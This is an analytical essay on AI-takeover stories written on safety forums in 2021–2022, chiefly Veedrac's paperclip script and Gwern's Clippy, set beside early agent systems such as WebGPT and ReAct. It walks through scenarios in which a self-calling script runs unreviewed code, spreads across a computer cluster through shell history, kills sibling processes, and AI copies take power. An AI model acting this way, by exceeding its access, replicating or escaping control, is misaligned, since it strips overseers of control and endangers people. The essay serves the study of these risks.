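# Stories of language models turned into agents that escape control, written before 2023

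## The stories, and what language models could do when they were written

In 2021 and 2022, a handful of writers on AI safety forums published stories about language models that escape human control. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. A pretrained language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text over a very large body of writing. In the stories, something turns such a model, or a close relative of it, into an agent, a system that chooses actions step by step to bring about a result and adjusts to what happens. In the darker ones, people then find they cannot stop it. The best known is Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, from March 2022, about a model that comes to call itself Clippy. Gwern offers it to help readers who have trouble picturing how a hard takeoff (a rise from roughly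 human-level to overwhelming ability within days or weeks) could happen with only known kinds of neural network and the known effects of making them larger.

The form became popular after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Earlier writing on AI takeover had mostly imagined a machine with a goal from the start, but GPT-3 continued text and had no obvious goal. Yet it could translate, answer questions and write simple code after reading a few examples, and larger versions did these things better than smaller ones. Anyone who expected bigger text predictors to lead to powerful AI, and who also feared a takeover, now had to explain how a text predictor could come to act. The forum user Veedrac complained in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story-essay of April 2022, that people who worried about limited models rarely gave a specific failure case, and that people who thought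 such models safe rarely said how powerful one would have to be to become dangerous. A writer who tells the events in order has to choose a mechanism. Some chose a few lines of code around the model, others the training process, and others a company that sets out to build an agent.

### A predictor, and the same predictor in a loop

Suppose someone gives a language model the request "Free up space on this computer." The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the model only continues it. It will probably continue with the kind of advice found on help pages, such as emptying the recycle bin, removing old programs, and moving large videos to an external drive. The advice may be good, but writing it doesn't free any space on the disk.

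Now a programmer writes twenty lines of ordinary code around the same model. The code adds a sentence to the prompt, explaining that any line beginning with RUN will go to the computer as a command and that the result will appear underneath. The program then works like this:

1. It sends the prompt to the model, which continues it with a RUN line that lists files by size.
2. It executes that command and pastes the list below the text.
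3. It sends the longer text back. The model is now continuing a document whose last lines show a 40-gigabyte video at the top of a list, and a likely next line is a command that deletes the video.
4. It deletes the video, pastes in the new amount of free space, and goes round again until the model outputs DONE.

Nobody has retrained the network in step 3, so it has exactly the same weights as the one that gave the harmless advice. But the model and the program together now take actions, receive the results and use them to choose the next action, so the pair meets the definition of an agent even though the model alone did not.

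The surrounding code is called a scaffold, and the ability to run commands, browse the web or use other software is called tool access. The growing text serves as memory for the model and scaffold together. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a scaffold for longer jobs has to store notes and feed the relevant ones back in.

The network could cause the loss of somebody's only wedding video without having a motive. A deletion command was a plausible next line, so the network produced it and the program ran it. The stories differ on how much worse than an accident such an arrangement could get, and on whether the network would first need a different kind of training.

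### What existed in 2021 and 2022

Researchers had a working version of this loop before most of the stories appeared. In *WebGPT* (December 2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser so that it could look up answers to questions. At each step, the program gave the model a written summary containing the question, the text at its current place on the page, and some other details. The model had to respond with one command from a short list, which let it search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage as a reference, or stop and write its answer. The program carried out the command and began again with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was what the summary recorded. In the main evaluations, a session could run to 100 actions.

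Prompting alone was not enough for GPT-3 to use the browser, because a model fresh from pretraining had not learned the format of the commands. The OpenAI team therefore collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people and trained the model to imitate them. It also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The team tried two ways of using that second model. One was reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when a reward follows them. The reward here came from a prediction of people's ratings, so this was training on human feedback. The other, cruder method was to produce up to 64 answers and keep the one with the highest predicted rating.

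Raters preferred the crude method's answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. They also preferred the crude method's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the most upvoted answers on the Reddit forum the questions came from 69% of the time. The 68% is the most relevant figure for the stories because it shows that extra computation at the moment of use, with no further training, improved the results. Nakano and colleagues suggest that many attempts help partly because the web is unpredictable, and the model can visit more sites before an answer is selected with hindsight. This loosely resembles tree search, which looks ahead through many possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. Gwern's Clippy relies heavily on tree search once it has computers to spare.

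The system was still narrow. It answered questions, and on a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true but only 54% were both true and informative, which was short of human performance. It had no commands for logging in, filling out a form or running code. Clippy escapes through a badly written web form, whereas the only website to which WebGPT could send text of its own was the search engine. Its access was close to read-only, though perhaps not entirely, because following a link still sends a request to somebody's server. Gwern notes in a footnote that such requests can do things like open garage doors on carelessly built systems.

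Two systems of spring 2022 extended the idea beyond the browser. In April researchers at Google described SayCan, which used a language model to choose a robot's next action from a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to a table. For each skill, the language model estimated how likely the skill's description was to be the next line of a plan, and a separately trained network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood. The system multiplied the two numbers, carried out the skill with the highest product, added that step to the plan and repeated. A language model could now move objects in a real kitchen, but only by using the listed skills. In May the Israeli company AI21 Labs described MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), in which a router passed each question to a suitable module: a calculator, a currency converter, a database, or the language model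 itself. This gave a model reliable arithmetic and access to facts newer than its training data.

*ReAct* (2022) came in October and is the closest of these systems to the simple loop of the example. Where WebGPT had needed thousands of demonstrations, ReAct's main version needed only a few worked examples in the prompt, which people made by typing their thoughts next to their actions. The formal idea fits in one line. If *A* is the set of actions that an environment accepts and *L* is the space of language, ReAct lets the model choose from the enlarged set

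*Â = A ∪ L*.

At each step the model may output an action, such as a search, or a piece of written reasoning. The reasoning changes nothing in the outside world, but it stays in the text and influences later actions. The researchers reported better results from combining reasoning and acting than from either alone. They also reported that prompting gave limited support for both behaviours, and ran initial experiments with further training to address this.

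Later work gives a reason to discount the result somewhat. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the method on tasks such as those in AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task at hand, rather than on mixing reasoning with action. Changes as slight as using synonyms in the examples could disrupt the system. If this is right, the prompted loops of 2022 were much further from the all-purpose problem solvers of the stories than their scores suggested.

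Also in October 2022, the programmer Harrison Chase released the first version of LangChain, an open-source library of ready-made parts for linking model calls to one another and to outside tools. It let hobbyists put together a scaffold without writing one from scratch, though it added no new ability.

When Gwern and Veedrac published in the spring of 2022, a language model could already browse live websites in a loop, and OpenAI's Codex, from 2021, could turn a plain description into a short program. ReAct and LangChain came half a year later. None of the systems described here changed its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) as it worked, pursued an open-ended aim for days, or copied itself to another machine, so the writers had to extrapolate those parts of their stories.

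### Where the stories appeared

Most of the stories appeared or circulated on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for discussing human reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a companion site with restricted posting, for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. The two sites share many posts and much of their readership. People have long posted fiction on LessWrong, and the site's *Fiction* tag page describes stories in the spirit of hard science fiction, in which an author takes the rules of some system to their extreme conclusions. Readers vote on posts, so scores give a rough measure of attention. By April 2025, Gwern's story had 407 points and 120 comments.

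AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, made a more organised effort. Its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected vignettes, which are short, concrete future histories written to test whether a general view about AI can be spelled out plausibly. The group said that hypothesised extinction scenarios and proposed safe scenarios most needed this test. Its procedure was to write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the objections died down.

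The project held two small workshops, and the one that mattered most for these stories took place online on 25 and 26 June 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk organised it with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) gave examples of the criticism he had in mind, such as asking whether the US government would do something at that point in a story, or why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build agents. Literary merit did not matter, and people could come just to criticise, according to the LessWrong notice, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*.

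The stories also covered subjects other than takeover. One commenter on that notice sketched a future in which AI makes persuasive ideologies easy to produce, research institutions fill up with ideologues, small civil wars follow, and the technology is lost in a long stagnation. Another vignette from 2021, credited only to "Katja", describes a hand-sized disk called Pepi that listens to and watches everything around its owner and makes recommendations, such as the omelette. The workshop's best-known product is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, from August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote one of 2023 that assumed the first was true, and continued this way to 2026. His standard was that he should not know of any other future history that was as detailed and clearly more plausible.

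This procedure is good at catching steps that could not happen, but it is much weaker as a guide to what will happen. Every added detail is one more thing that has to come true, and critics who share the writer's assumptions will run out of objections early. AI Impacts did not claim otherwise, and stated that it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios. The same caution applies to its reading list, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), which includes works that are plausible or "correctly evocative" and gives them ratings it describes as very rough.

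Gwern and Veedrac wrote outside the project. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* began as a reply in a discussion thread, and Veedrac was reacting to an aside by the blogger Scott Alexander about whether "consequentialist" just means "agent-like". Some writers outside the workshop also tested their stories on critical readers. Edouard Harris thanks Kokotajlo and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah for comments on *AI takeoff story*, from September 2021, which is set in a world where making a network bigger is enough to make it smarter. The story drew far less attention than Gwern's, with 76 points and 13 comments. Two stories from spring 2022 under the same LessWrong tag, Logan Zoellner's "The Last Paperclip" and Veedrac's "Post-history is written by the martyrs", had 63 and 50 points.

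In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover" on the Alignment Forum. She did not present it as fiction, but its long argument is built around an imagined company and its model, Alex.

### The stories compared

| Story | Author and date | What turns the model into an agent | Tools | Do people lose control? | How it ends |
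|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Code that links many prompts together; later, training on games | Online games and conversation with users | No | The history stops in 2026 |
| *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* | Gwern Branwen, March 2022 | Training for reward on a huge range of tasks, together with text about rogue AI that the model reads on the way | Live websites and programming | Yes | Clippy wipes out humanity |
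| *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* | Veedrac, April 2022 | A short script, written by the model, that calls the model again | The command line of the user's computer | Only in a what-if branch | The user leaves the script alone; in the branch where the user runs it, everyone dies |
| "Without specific countermeasures" | Ajeya Cotra, July 2022 | A developer's decision to train the model on human feedback until it can do a remote worker's job | An ordinary computer | Yes | Copies of Alex take power |

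Few of these stories exactly match the description "a language model becomes an agent and escapes control", and the best-known one, Gwern's story about Clippy, does not. Clippy starts as HQU, a system that an evolutionary search builds from simple mathematical operations and rewards for success in simulated games. Predicting text is one of its many training tasks, which also include navigating web pages, entering programming competitions and playing against other agents. A reader can therefore accept Gwern's whole plot while doubting that a text predictor could want anything. Cotra's Alex is also more than a language model by the time it is dangerous, because its developer has trained it for a long time with reinforcement learning on real tasks.

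Kokotajlo's story does include large pretrained networks with code around them, but it ends before any takeover. He meant to continue until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", so the missing takeover is not a forecast that control would hold. Veedrac's story has the purest language model in the group, a text predictor with no memory between calls and no wants of its own. In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the model's user reads the script, decides against running it, and moves on to the next task.

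## The view that a simple loop around a harmless model is enough

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is the strongest statement of this view, because it concedes almost everything to the other side. Veedrac gives the model no secret goals and assumes that its training went as planned. The trouble comes instead from a script of fewer than ten lines. The model's builder, whom the story addresses as "you", has read the arguments about AI risk and has deliberately chosen a system with gaps in its abilities. The model is a GPT, from the same family of text predictors as GPT-3, and its intuition is perhaps one or two standard deviations better than that of any human who has ever lived.

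### Six reasons to think the model safe

The narrator gives these reasons before anything happens:

1. **No wants.** The model answers as well as it can because training shaped it to. Training never rewarded it for gathering resources so as to answer better later, so no such drive had a chance to form.
2. **No planning.** The model has no memory between uses. Its thinking lasts for one forward pass, a single run of the text through the layers of the network, which the narrator equates with about ten seconds of human thought. Almost all its training consisted of predicting existing texts. Only a short final stage had it continue its own output, and that stage left most of the weights fixed.
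3. **No superhuman insight.** It often improvises better ideas than a person would, but people can still check them. Nothing it works out carries over to the next use, so its knowledge can't build up.
4. **No grounding in the real world.** Its training texts mixed fact with fiction and never mentioned this particular model. It has no preference for acting on the real world over an invented one.
5. **Incomplete knowledge.** The weights don't contain today's date, the model's location or the layout of the machines in some factory. A disastrous plan would get such details wrong.
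6. **No robustness.** The network is a pile of specific tricks and memorised material. It lacks a compact reasoning procedure that could simply run for longer and get further.

The first and fourth reasons concern motives, and the other four concern ability. Those four describe a single call to the network. They do not cover what many calls could do if a program passed each result to the next call.

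Veedrac interrupts the story here and asks readers to write down which of the six reasons they expect to fail. One reader objected to the whole set-up, arguing that a builder who relies only on the model's deficiencies for safety has already made a mistake, because a larger model of the same kind would foreseeably be unsafe. Veedrac had never meant to claim that the model was safe, and called it a useful test dummy that forces people to be concrete. But Veedrac also disagreed that size was the only difference. Most of the six reasons describe the kind of computation that training produces, and developers have a good deal of control over that. Veedrac thought people would probably have to accept some system that would be deadly only if its abilities were unlimited.

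### What the script does

The user needs a lot of paperclips by the next day and types a question into the model's question-and-answer program. The model's first answer is to buy them online. That would work, but the user wants something more creative and asks for a better way. This time the model responds with a shell script, which is a short file of commands for a computer to run in order. In plain words, the script does the following:

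1. It gives a short name to the command that calls the model, so that later lines can use it.
2. It stores a standard opening for every request. The opening states that the text is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and it explains how to call the model again.
3. It sends the model this opening with an instruction to list ideas, one per line.
4. For each idea, it calls the model afresh, requests code that would carry out the idea, and immediately runs whatever code comes back.

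Step 4 runs code that no person has read. Step 2 is easier to overlook, but it lets the calls multiply. Each new call includes instructions for making further calls, and the returned code runs where the short name and the standard opening are already defined. A program written by the model can therefore call the model to get more programs, which can do the same, and the script sets no limit on how many times this repeats.

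The opening also changes the user's request for "lots" of paperclips, which one large order would satisfy, to the script's goal of "the most", which an order of any size would leave unfinished.

In the story, the user takes a few moments to understand all this and finds no sign of a hidden motive. The script can be explained without one. The model's training texts include a lot of code and writing about language models, from which it could have learned that models can write simple programs and that a helpful assistant would know this and use that ability. The model's only information about what it was came from the line in the prompt that described the speaker as a language model.

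The model had no information about how the user's computer runs it, so it made up a plausible command for the script to call it with. If the computer had no program of that name, the first call would fail, no ideas would come back, and the script would end without doing anything. The script as printed in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also contains a misspelling that makes the loop store each idea under one name and look it up under another, so the requests for code would leave out the idea. The misspelling may just be Veedrac's mistake. Still, the script has to work before it can escape control, so either somebody has to repair it or the model has to be a better programmer than this sample suggests.

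The user does not run the script. The harms they have in mind are modest, such as thousands of emails to anybody who might be interested, or a dozen automated orders on Amazon. They take the model's original advice and give the script little further thought. Veedrac accepts that a reader could find this reassuring, since an intelligent agent trying to get the code run would have been harder to refuse.

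### If the user had run it

Veedrac then imagines the other choice and describes three ways it could go. The code might crash, because errors in one generated program spread to the rest. It might make some headway by trying many reasonable ideas at once, and leave the user with a heap of unwanted purchases. In the third case, the programs begin to improve the arrangement that produced them:

1. One call to the model returns the suggestion that the effort needs better coordination, for instance by measuring the time left and passing the figure to later calls.
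2. The code for this suggestion can't alter the script above it, which is already running. It therefore creates a new version of the whole script with the change built in.
3. Calls from the new version bring more suggestions of this sort. Some programs inspect the computer they are running on and insert what they find into later prompts.
4. The programs spread to other machines in the local cluster. They find the way in through the shell's history, a record of commands that people typed earlier. Many programs fail, but others contain code for handling errors, and only one branch has to survive.
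5. The swarm is wasteful at first, since many branches unknowingly repeat each other's work. Then one branch starts saving its results in a database and calling the model to summarise and criticise them.
6. This branch is now much better organised than the rest. It shuts them down and keeps copies of their programs, so that it can check later whether it still preserves their intent.

A reader asked how one branch could shut down its siblings. Veedrac explained that the branches are ordinary processes running with the same permissions, so a standard command for ending a process is enough. That is correct, and it shows how much the scenario depends on default settings. Separate permissions for each generated program would have blocked step 6, and an account without access to the cluster would have blocked step 4.

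The network's weights never change, so the model is no smarter at the end than at the start. The memory, coordination and self-revision come from the programs and files around it. Veedrac considers even the original script an agent, because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. But the script tries each idea once and never checks the result. If an agent has to adjust to what happens, the structure becomes an agent only in step 3, when programs start to return their results.

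The six reasons can now be set against the structure as a whole:

| Reason to think the model safe | What makes up for the lack when the script runs |
|---|---|
| No wants | The standard opening puts the goal into every request |
| No planning | The output of one call goes into the prompt of another, and a database keeps the results |
| No superhuman insight | Saved results can build up, and better-organised branches replace worse ones |
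| No grounding | Commands return facts about the actual computer |
| Incomplete knowledge | The same commands fill gaps about the computer, but not about the world beyond it |
| No robustness | Programs handle errors, and many branches run at once |

Supplying a goal, a memory and some facts about the computer is ordinary programming, but supplying insight is much harder. A database stores whatever the model produced, including its mistakes, and further calls to the model can't separate the mistakes from the good ideas unless the model judges ideas better than it generates them. Veedrac assumes that the model judges them well enough for the process to take off.

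The story's other weak spot is the swarm's knowledge of the outside world. The swarm reorganises itself at great speed, but in the story it never places an order or counts any paperclips. Veedrac goes straight from a well-organised cluster of computers to the statement that "you" are dead, without explaining how it happened. This is a real gap, since Veedrac complains that people rarely give specific failure cases.

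### The argument without the story

By "optimality" Veedrac means how closely something approaches a best answer. In the title, the tiger is this quality, and agents are merely the teeth with which it does damage. The argument comes to this:

1. Training on an enormous range of text makes a model good at answering questions in general, including questions unlike any it met in training.
2. When a request is practical and open-ended, some of the most effective answers involve setting up an agent.
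3. A model can give such an answer without having goals of its own. It only has to contain a rough knowledge of the tool and a rough estimate that the tool would work.
4. Somebody acts on the answer.
5. An agent that pursues an open-ended goal with enough ability causes enormous harm along the way.

*Conclusion:* a model without goals can lead to a catastrophe, and keeping the model itself from being an agent does not remove the danger.

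Premise 3 is Veedrac's main contribution. Some people have proposed avoiding the risks of an agent by building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Critics often reply that wanting to give good answers is already a goal, and defenders respond that an oracle could give good answers without wanting to. Veedrac accepts the defenders' point but argues that the danger remains. The script supports premise 3 well because it is short, looks useful, and its existence can be explained without motives.

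Veedrac also argues from human history that evolution, individuals, companies and countries have all pursued ends of their own, and hardly any of them aimed at nuclear annihilation or engineered viruses. People came close to these dangers by getting very good at other things. Terrorists did not discover the secrets of DNA as part of a long plan to end humanity. The comparison makes it believable that harm can arise without a harmful goal. It helps less in judging how *quickly* a text predictor could produce such harm, because the human developments took thousands of years and the work of millions of people.

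The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which it uses in a weaker and a stronger form. A predictor produces likely text, and the likely answer to a question about paperclips is to buy some, which is what the model answered first. Writing the script takes only slightly more ability. A competent programmer could do it in a few minutes, so the by-product of training that Veedrac calls "a small sliver of general optimality" may well be enough. The swarm requires far more, because call after call has to return code that works and improves the whole, in a situation that no training text described. Veedrac concedes that nothing in training aimed at answers so much better than the ones the model learned from. A reader can therefore accept that a harmless model would write the script and still doubt that the script would become dangerous. Developers have since built many looped systems, and the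 behaviour of those systems is better evidence on this than the story.

One commenter rejected the premise, calling "general optimality" a fake concept. No program can compress every book in the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary collection of all possible books, because most of them are random letters with no pattern to exploit. Likewise, the commenter argued, no predictor can be good at everything, and "general" only makes sense once someone has chosen which texts count. Veedrac answered that this is true but empty, because it concerns a world where no observation bears on any other. That seems right, since the questions people ask are not random letters. But the reply only establishes that a model *can* be good at a wide range of things, and gives little indication of how wide.

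Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who greatly fears AI takeover, doubted that this argument applied very widely. Veedrac quotes him saying it was unclear whether a "GPT-5", trained on human text and then on human judgements of its output, would ever find the deep patterns behind scientific work. Veedrac chose the paperclip example partly to get around this doubt, because each step is short enough that such a model might conceivably manage it, and the improvement comes from how the steps fit together.

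The later part of the essay tries to reach the same conclusion without the script. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it recommends getting another model to write the code. If the user wants only advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology, and the factory then contains a machine that could kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong string of data. If the user instead asks for help only with normal technology, computers improve so much that someone else builds a dangerous AI.

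The first of these variations makes a fair point about how easy it is to get around such a ban. The nanotechnology case needs a much stronger premise 1, because it depends on an invention far beyond anything people can do now, and the narrator had said the model's ideas would stay within what people can check. The last case applies to anybody who designs a faster chip, so it gives no particular reason to worry about language models. Veedrac uses these cases to support the more general point that great skill at general tasks brings dangerous things within reach, and does not claim that these risks are as hard to manage as the risk from AI agents.

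### Does a predictor already plan?

Several readers thought the narrator's six reasons were weaker than Veedrac had allowed. One took up the invitation to name the steps that fail and went through most of the list. This reader argued that a model may have no wants, but it predicts the words of people who do, and that includes predicting the plans in their texts. The reader also argued that a model's thinking continues past one forward pass, because everything it writes goes back into its input. A few pages are enough to set out a plan, revise it and follow it, and the model can copy important details forward before they drop out of the context window. The reader added that models already did better on some problems when they worked step by step than when they answered at once.

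Veedrac replied that the model would have to do this in practice, not just be able to, and that hardly any of its training text would have encouraged it. A predictor that kept repeating old passages to keep them in the window would predict ordinary documents badly, and training would penalise it heavily. Veedrac still thought the reader was looking in the right direction, and conceded that this defence might fail at some inconvenient point. Most of the abilities on the reader's list appear in the story, but they belong to the structure that the script creates.

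Veedrac's defence works for a model left to continue ordinary documents. It is much weaker for a model in use, because the habit of keeping notes doesn't have to arise by itself during training. The person who writes the prompt can ask for a running list of notes or show a few examples of one. ReAct did roughly this half a year later.

Another reader followed the story until a copy of the model notices that it belongs to a poorly coordinated agent. "This is where you lost me," the reader wrote, and asked since when the model had been modelling a mind, let alone its own role in an agent. The narrator had said, after all, that the model had no conception of itself. Veedrac answered with a prompt that the swarm might generate. It states that the text belongs to a tree of language model calls whose goal is to get the most paperclips, lists the scripts for making more calls with their estimated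 cost, and asks which tasks would best advance the goal. A model can continue this prompt sensibly without believing any of it, and a sensible continuation would include proposals for coordinating the calls.

This answer largely succeeds and is clearer than the passage it defends. Words like "notices" and "decides" make it sound as if the network had acquired a point of view, when only its input text has changed. A third reader counted about 120 uses of "it" in the essay and often could not tell whether the word referred to the whole swarm, a single program or one call to the model. This ambiguity affects the main claim, because Veedrac's argument depends on distinguishing the model from the structure around it. The answer does not explain how the first informative prompt comes about, given that the original script opens with only the goal and the instructions for calling the model.

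A reader later saw a similarity in a blog post called "Building A Virtual Machine inside ChatGPT". Its writer had OpenAI's chatbot imitate a computer terminal, then used the terminal to visit an imaginary internet and found an imaginary copy of the chatbot there. The copy answered questions as a large language model would. This fits Veedrac's claim that facts in the prompt can substitute for self-knowledge. But the chatbot made up the whole computer, so the case provides no evidence that such answers would be coherent on a real one.

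### Can planning be separated from acting?

The longest dispute began with a reader's summary of the story. According to the summary, the danger comes from optimisation power (roughly, the ability to find very good answers), and "agency is orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that either can vary without the other. Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. In another thread, Veedrac described agency as a way to use power rather than a source of it. A dog, for example, has goals and acts on them, but this alone doesn't make it dangerous.

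A critic called the claim about orthogonality clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The critic also suspected that Veedrac had started from a high-level intuition, built elaborate explanations of it and presented them as an argument. The critic aimed much of this complaint at the readers who had voted for the post.

Veedrac defended the distinction between working out the steps of a good plan and sending those steps out of the computer, or wanting them sent, and argued that agency is mostly a matter of the second. The critic responded that carrying out a plan also requires thinking, so it is misleading to imagine agency being added to a finished plan. Yudkowsky had argued that a single line of code separates an AI that answers questions from one that acts. The critic accepted this for an AI of unlimited ability, but warned that thinking about that case leads to confusion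 about realistic systems.

According to Veedrac, the story contains no such finished plan. The model produces each step when asked, based on what has happened so far. Veedrac argued that the power comes from the ability to produce a good next step, and that carrying out the step makes the system an agent. The critic then admitted to not having read the post very carefully and apologised for seeming to question Veedrac's motives, but kept the objection.

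Veedrac is right about a single step, since the same network can suggest the same command whether or not a program runs it. The critic has the better case over a long task, because a good fifth step depends on how the first four turned out, and someone or something has to take those steps to find out. Veedrac's swarm, for example, improves only after its programs have run and left results behind. "Orthogonal" is therefore too strong. But if acting improves the results, the people who use the model have a reason to let it act, which makes the predictor on its own look less safe as a long-term arrangement.

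Another reader took Yudkowsky's view to be that optimality and agency are the same thing. On this reading, the story shows a somewhat coherent optimiser finding a more coherent one by chance, and the second need not inherit the first's goals. Veedrac kept the two ideas separate, because a nuclear weapon is nearly optimal for its purpose without being an agent, and the best-fitting line on a chart doesn't optimise anything.

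### Are extreme results dangerous in themselves?

Premise 5 led one reader to restate the thesis more abstractly, as the claim that pushing hard enough in any direction requires powerful capabilities, and that powerful capabilities are dangerous. In this version, the thesis is not fundamentally about agents. The reader argued that agents happen to be the most generally useful of these capabilities in our universe, but that something like nanotechnology could have filled the same role. Veedrac thought this was mostly a very good summary.

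Another reader objected that most extreme results are harmless, even when the process that produces them is dangerous. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might require dangerous equipment, but the result is a number on paper. Veedrac argued that the number is safe because the range of possible answers is narrow, which leaves little room for anything harmful. A standard procedure for solving equations by repeated approximation is safe for the same reason. But if someone asks for the shortest program that would get the measurement made, the possible answers include almost anything a program can do. Veedrac accepted that some targets are harmless however exactly one hits them, such as a dumpling that weighs precisely one kilogram, but said that a baseball made as fast as possible could end the world.

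The reader who had written the summary then suggested why this might hold in general. People need many conditions to stay within narrow bands, from the oxygen in the air to the virulence of viruses. Pushing one quantity to an extreme, or even holding it at an exact value, requires moving the world far from its present state, which will move other quantities too. If the world still looks normal, nobody has optimised anything very hard. Veedrac agreed and added that a baseball at extreme speed would also produce extreme radiation.

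This is a good argument about unlimited optimisation, but the model in the paperclip story has only somewhat better intuition than the best human. Such a model might stop after ordering a few hundred thousand paperclips and running up a large bill. The wording of the task also matters a lot. The dumpling example is safe because its target is specific and easy to reach, and a script that ordered ten boxes and then stopped would be safe for the same reason. Veedrac's script removes that protection by replacing "lots" with "the most", although it keeps the deadline of tomorrow.

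### Who would run the code?

In the story, a careful user reads the script and does not run it. One commenter replied with the title of a post on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, announcing a tool that used GPT-3 to turn plain English requests into terminal commands. In the commenter's view, bored programmers were already doing what the story's user declined to do.

Veedrac was not much interested in this example. Veedrac argued that code from GPT-3 was no threat to humanity, and that if it had been, the public could not have prevented disaster by declining to use a terminal tool. Veedrac also worried that readers would conclude only "don't run code from neural networks". The intended lesson was that the indirect consequences of a model's answers matter more as the model becomes more powerful. Code is a fast and precise way for text to affect the world, but there are many others.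 The commenter agreed about GPT-3 and called the remark half a joke, but was serious that someone would run such code and could easily build a tool to do so at the press of a button.

The commenter's point is stronger than Veedrac's reply suggests, because it supports premise 4, which the story leaves unsupported. One careful user can't protect against the danger when thousands of people have the same model and each can make the choice separately. *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* (Ruthenis, 2022) describes an imaginary weapon and links to Veedrac's story as an alternate framing. One of its readers similarly remarked that some people may play with the technology without aiming it at anything.

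Another reader of Veedrac's story wondered whether training on human feedback would help, since raters could give low ratings to code in which a model calls itself. The reader expected this to make the model somewhat less useful, so a developer who did it would be selling a weaker product than one who didn't.

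## The view that training makes the agent: the Clippy story

In Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, the agent forms inside a training run, which a researcher starts because a reviewer has asked for error bars on his results. The network's weights keep changing, and nobody has to run a careless script. In Veedrac's story, the weights stay the same and the danger comes from the programs around the network.

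The researcher works at an invented company, MoogleBook, on programs that design neural networks without human help. He submits the job and goes out to bars in San Francisco, expecting results by the next afternoon. Gwern's chapter headings give the time elapsed from that point: one second, one minute, one hour, one day, one week. Within the first day, while the researcher is still asleep, the model becomes an agent and escapes.

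### What the training run does

The job is an evolutionary search, which generates many candidate programs, tests them, keeps the better ones and varies those again. Gwern presents the result, HQU, as a descendant of AutoML-Zero, a Google project in which a similar search started from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way to train them. HQU's search also starts from basic operations, and it tests its candidates in games. Gwern admits that evolution is a very stupid way to optimise anything, but argues that the target is small, since about 1,000 bits can describe a good network design. But 1,000 bits still allow 2^1000 different descriptions, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, so the search can't try them all and depends on partly good designs leading to better ones.

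HQU also has to learn how to learn, which researchers call meta-learning. A network that trains in one maze learns that maze. If it trains in thousands of mazes and gets only a few tries in each, it does best by learning how to explore a maze it has never seen. The inner loop is the network's adaptation to each maze, and the outer loop improves that adaptation over many mazes. In Gwern's telling, the outer loop teaches HQU that "seizing control of the environment" generally solves problems. This is the earliest sign of an agent in the story, well before any mention of Clippy. But in a board game, controlling the environment might mean holding the centre of the board, and a habit of doing that is very different from a habit of taking over the computer that runs the game.

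The story's third assumption is continual learning. Unlike the browsing and tool-using systems of 2022, HQU updates its weights during each task, and MoogleBook copies the final weights into the next task. The usual obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, but Gwern assumes that this no longer happens in sufficiently large networks. The plot needs this assumption because an idea HQU has during one task must carry over to the next.

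One commenter on the LessWrong post of *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* had read many of the papers behind the story and still could not work out how these loops fit together. The commenter asked whether HQU, if it was a single run through a series of tasks, would lose its picture of the world when the run ended. The commenter also asked why some slightly simpler system had not already taken over, if MoogleBook could do huge numbers of such runs. The picture is not lost, because the weights are copied forward. Gwern relies on luck to answer the second question. At some point HQU makes a slightly better design choice than usual, and the gains compound.

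### Why the company trains an agent

MoogleBook could have trained HQU only to predict text, but it adds tasks with rewards because, as Gwern puts it, tool AIs are less useful to the company than agent AIs. The line condenses Gwern's earlier essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", which answers a proposal to keep AI safe by building only tools that give people information and leave the decisions to them. The essay argues that a business that lets its AI act will outcompete one that waits for a person to approve each step. It also argues that a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and where to use its computation will learn more than one that only receives examples, so acting makes a system better even at the work of a tool AI.

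The story illustrates the second argument with one of HQU's tasks, navigating web pages in order to predict the next word of a text. HQU can look up facts that a pure predictor would have to guess. WebGPT, the browsing version of GPT-3, had just shown a modest form of this ability.

For readers who think a company might train a model without rewards, Gwern falls back on the argument, also made by one of Veedrac's readers, that a model trained to predict human text learns to imitate people who have aims. This is a weaker route to a dangerous agent, because imitating many people with different aims doesn't give a model any particular aim of its own. In the story, HQU learns from both rewards and text, and the step that makes it dangerous depends on both.

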